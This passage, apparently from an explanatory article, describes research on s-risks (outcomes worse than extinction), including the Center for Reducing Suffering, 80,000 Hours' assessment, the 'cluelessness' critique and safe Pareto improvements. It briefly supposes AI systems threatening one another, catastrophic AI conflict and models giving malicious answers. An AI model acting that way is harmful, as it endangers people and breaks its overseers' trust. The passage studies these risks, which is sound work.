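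The center did follow up some of the more unusual questions. In 2022 it published a detailed model of how common aliens are, which bears on Tomasik's question of whether aliens would colonize space if humans didn't. It has also studied evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that a person's choice to cooperate is evidence that similar agents far away will cooperate too. By 2024, it had published a post expressing skepticism that this idea should guide the actions of humans or early AIs.

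### Wider uptake

The Center for Reducing Suffering studies suffering-focused ethics and practical ways to reduce s-risks. It uses Baumann's typology, which divides s-risks into those caused intentionally, those that are side effects, and those that occur naturally. Baumann's 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst* introduced the subject to a general audience. Academics have mostly been interested in particular methods and results. Game theorists can work on safe Pareto improvements, and machine learning researchers on emergent misalignment, without having heard of s-risks.

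80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, published a profile of s-risks in September 2022 and rated work on them "sometimes recommended". It estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on the problem. It guessed that outcomes worse than extinction were much less likely than extinction, and knew of fewer good opportunities to work on them than on its top priorities. By November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed s-risks among its "emerging priorities", below core problems such as loss of control over AI.

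### Can anyone tell whether this work helps?

The most serious criticism of the field is that nobody can tell whether its work reduces s-risks. Researchers can measure how often a model gives malicious answers, but they can't observe a fall in the probability of an event that may be centuries away. Work that looks helpful might also backfire. For example, publishing ways to make AI threats less harmful could make people more willing to build AIs that threaten each other.

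In its beginner's guide, the center calls this problem "cluelessness" and answers mainly that people may be able to influence which long-lasting state the world enters. If the first superintelligent AI keeps its goals permanently, making those goals less cruel could matter for a very long time. Researchers would then have to predict only how their work affects that AI, which is a smaller problem, though they would still have to know which goals and habits are dangerous. The center has also begun studying when its interventions would reduce s-risks and when they could make things worse.

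Some of its researchers have drawn a more radical conclusion. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé consider setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. They argue that this favors helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. Someone who accepts the argument needs a particular reason to treat work on s-risks as an exception.

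The value of the center's work on safe Pareto improvements depends on unknown probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophic AI conflict that a safe Pareto improvement would prevent, and a 90% chance that the AIs will use one without any help, which leaves a 1% risk. If the center's research raises the 90% to 91%, it lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which would be a remarkable achievement for a small charity. If it instead leads a developer to make a hasty commitment that lowers the 90% to 89%, it raises the risk by the same amount.
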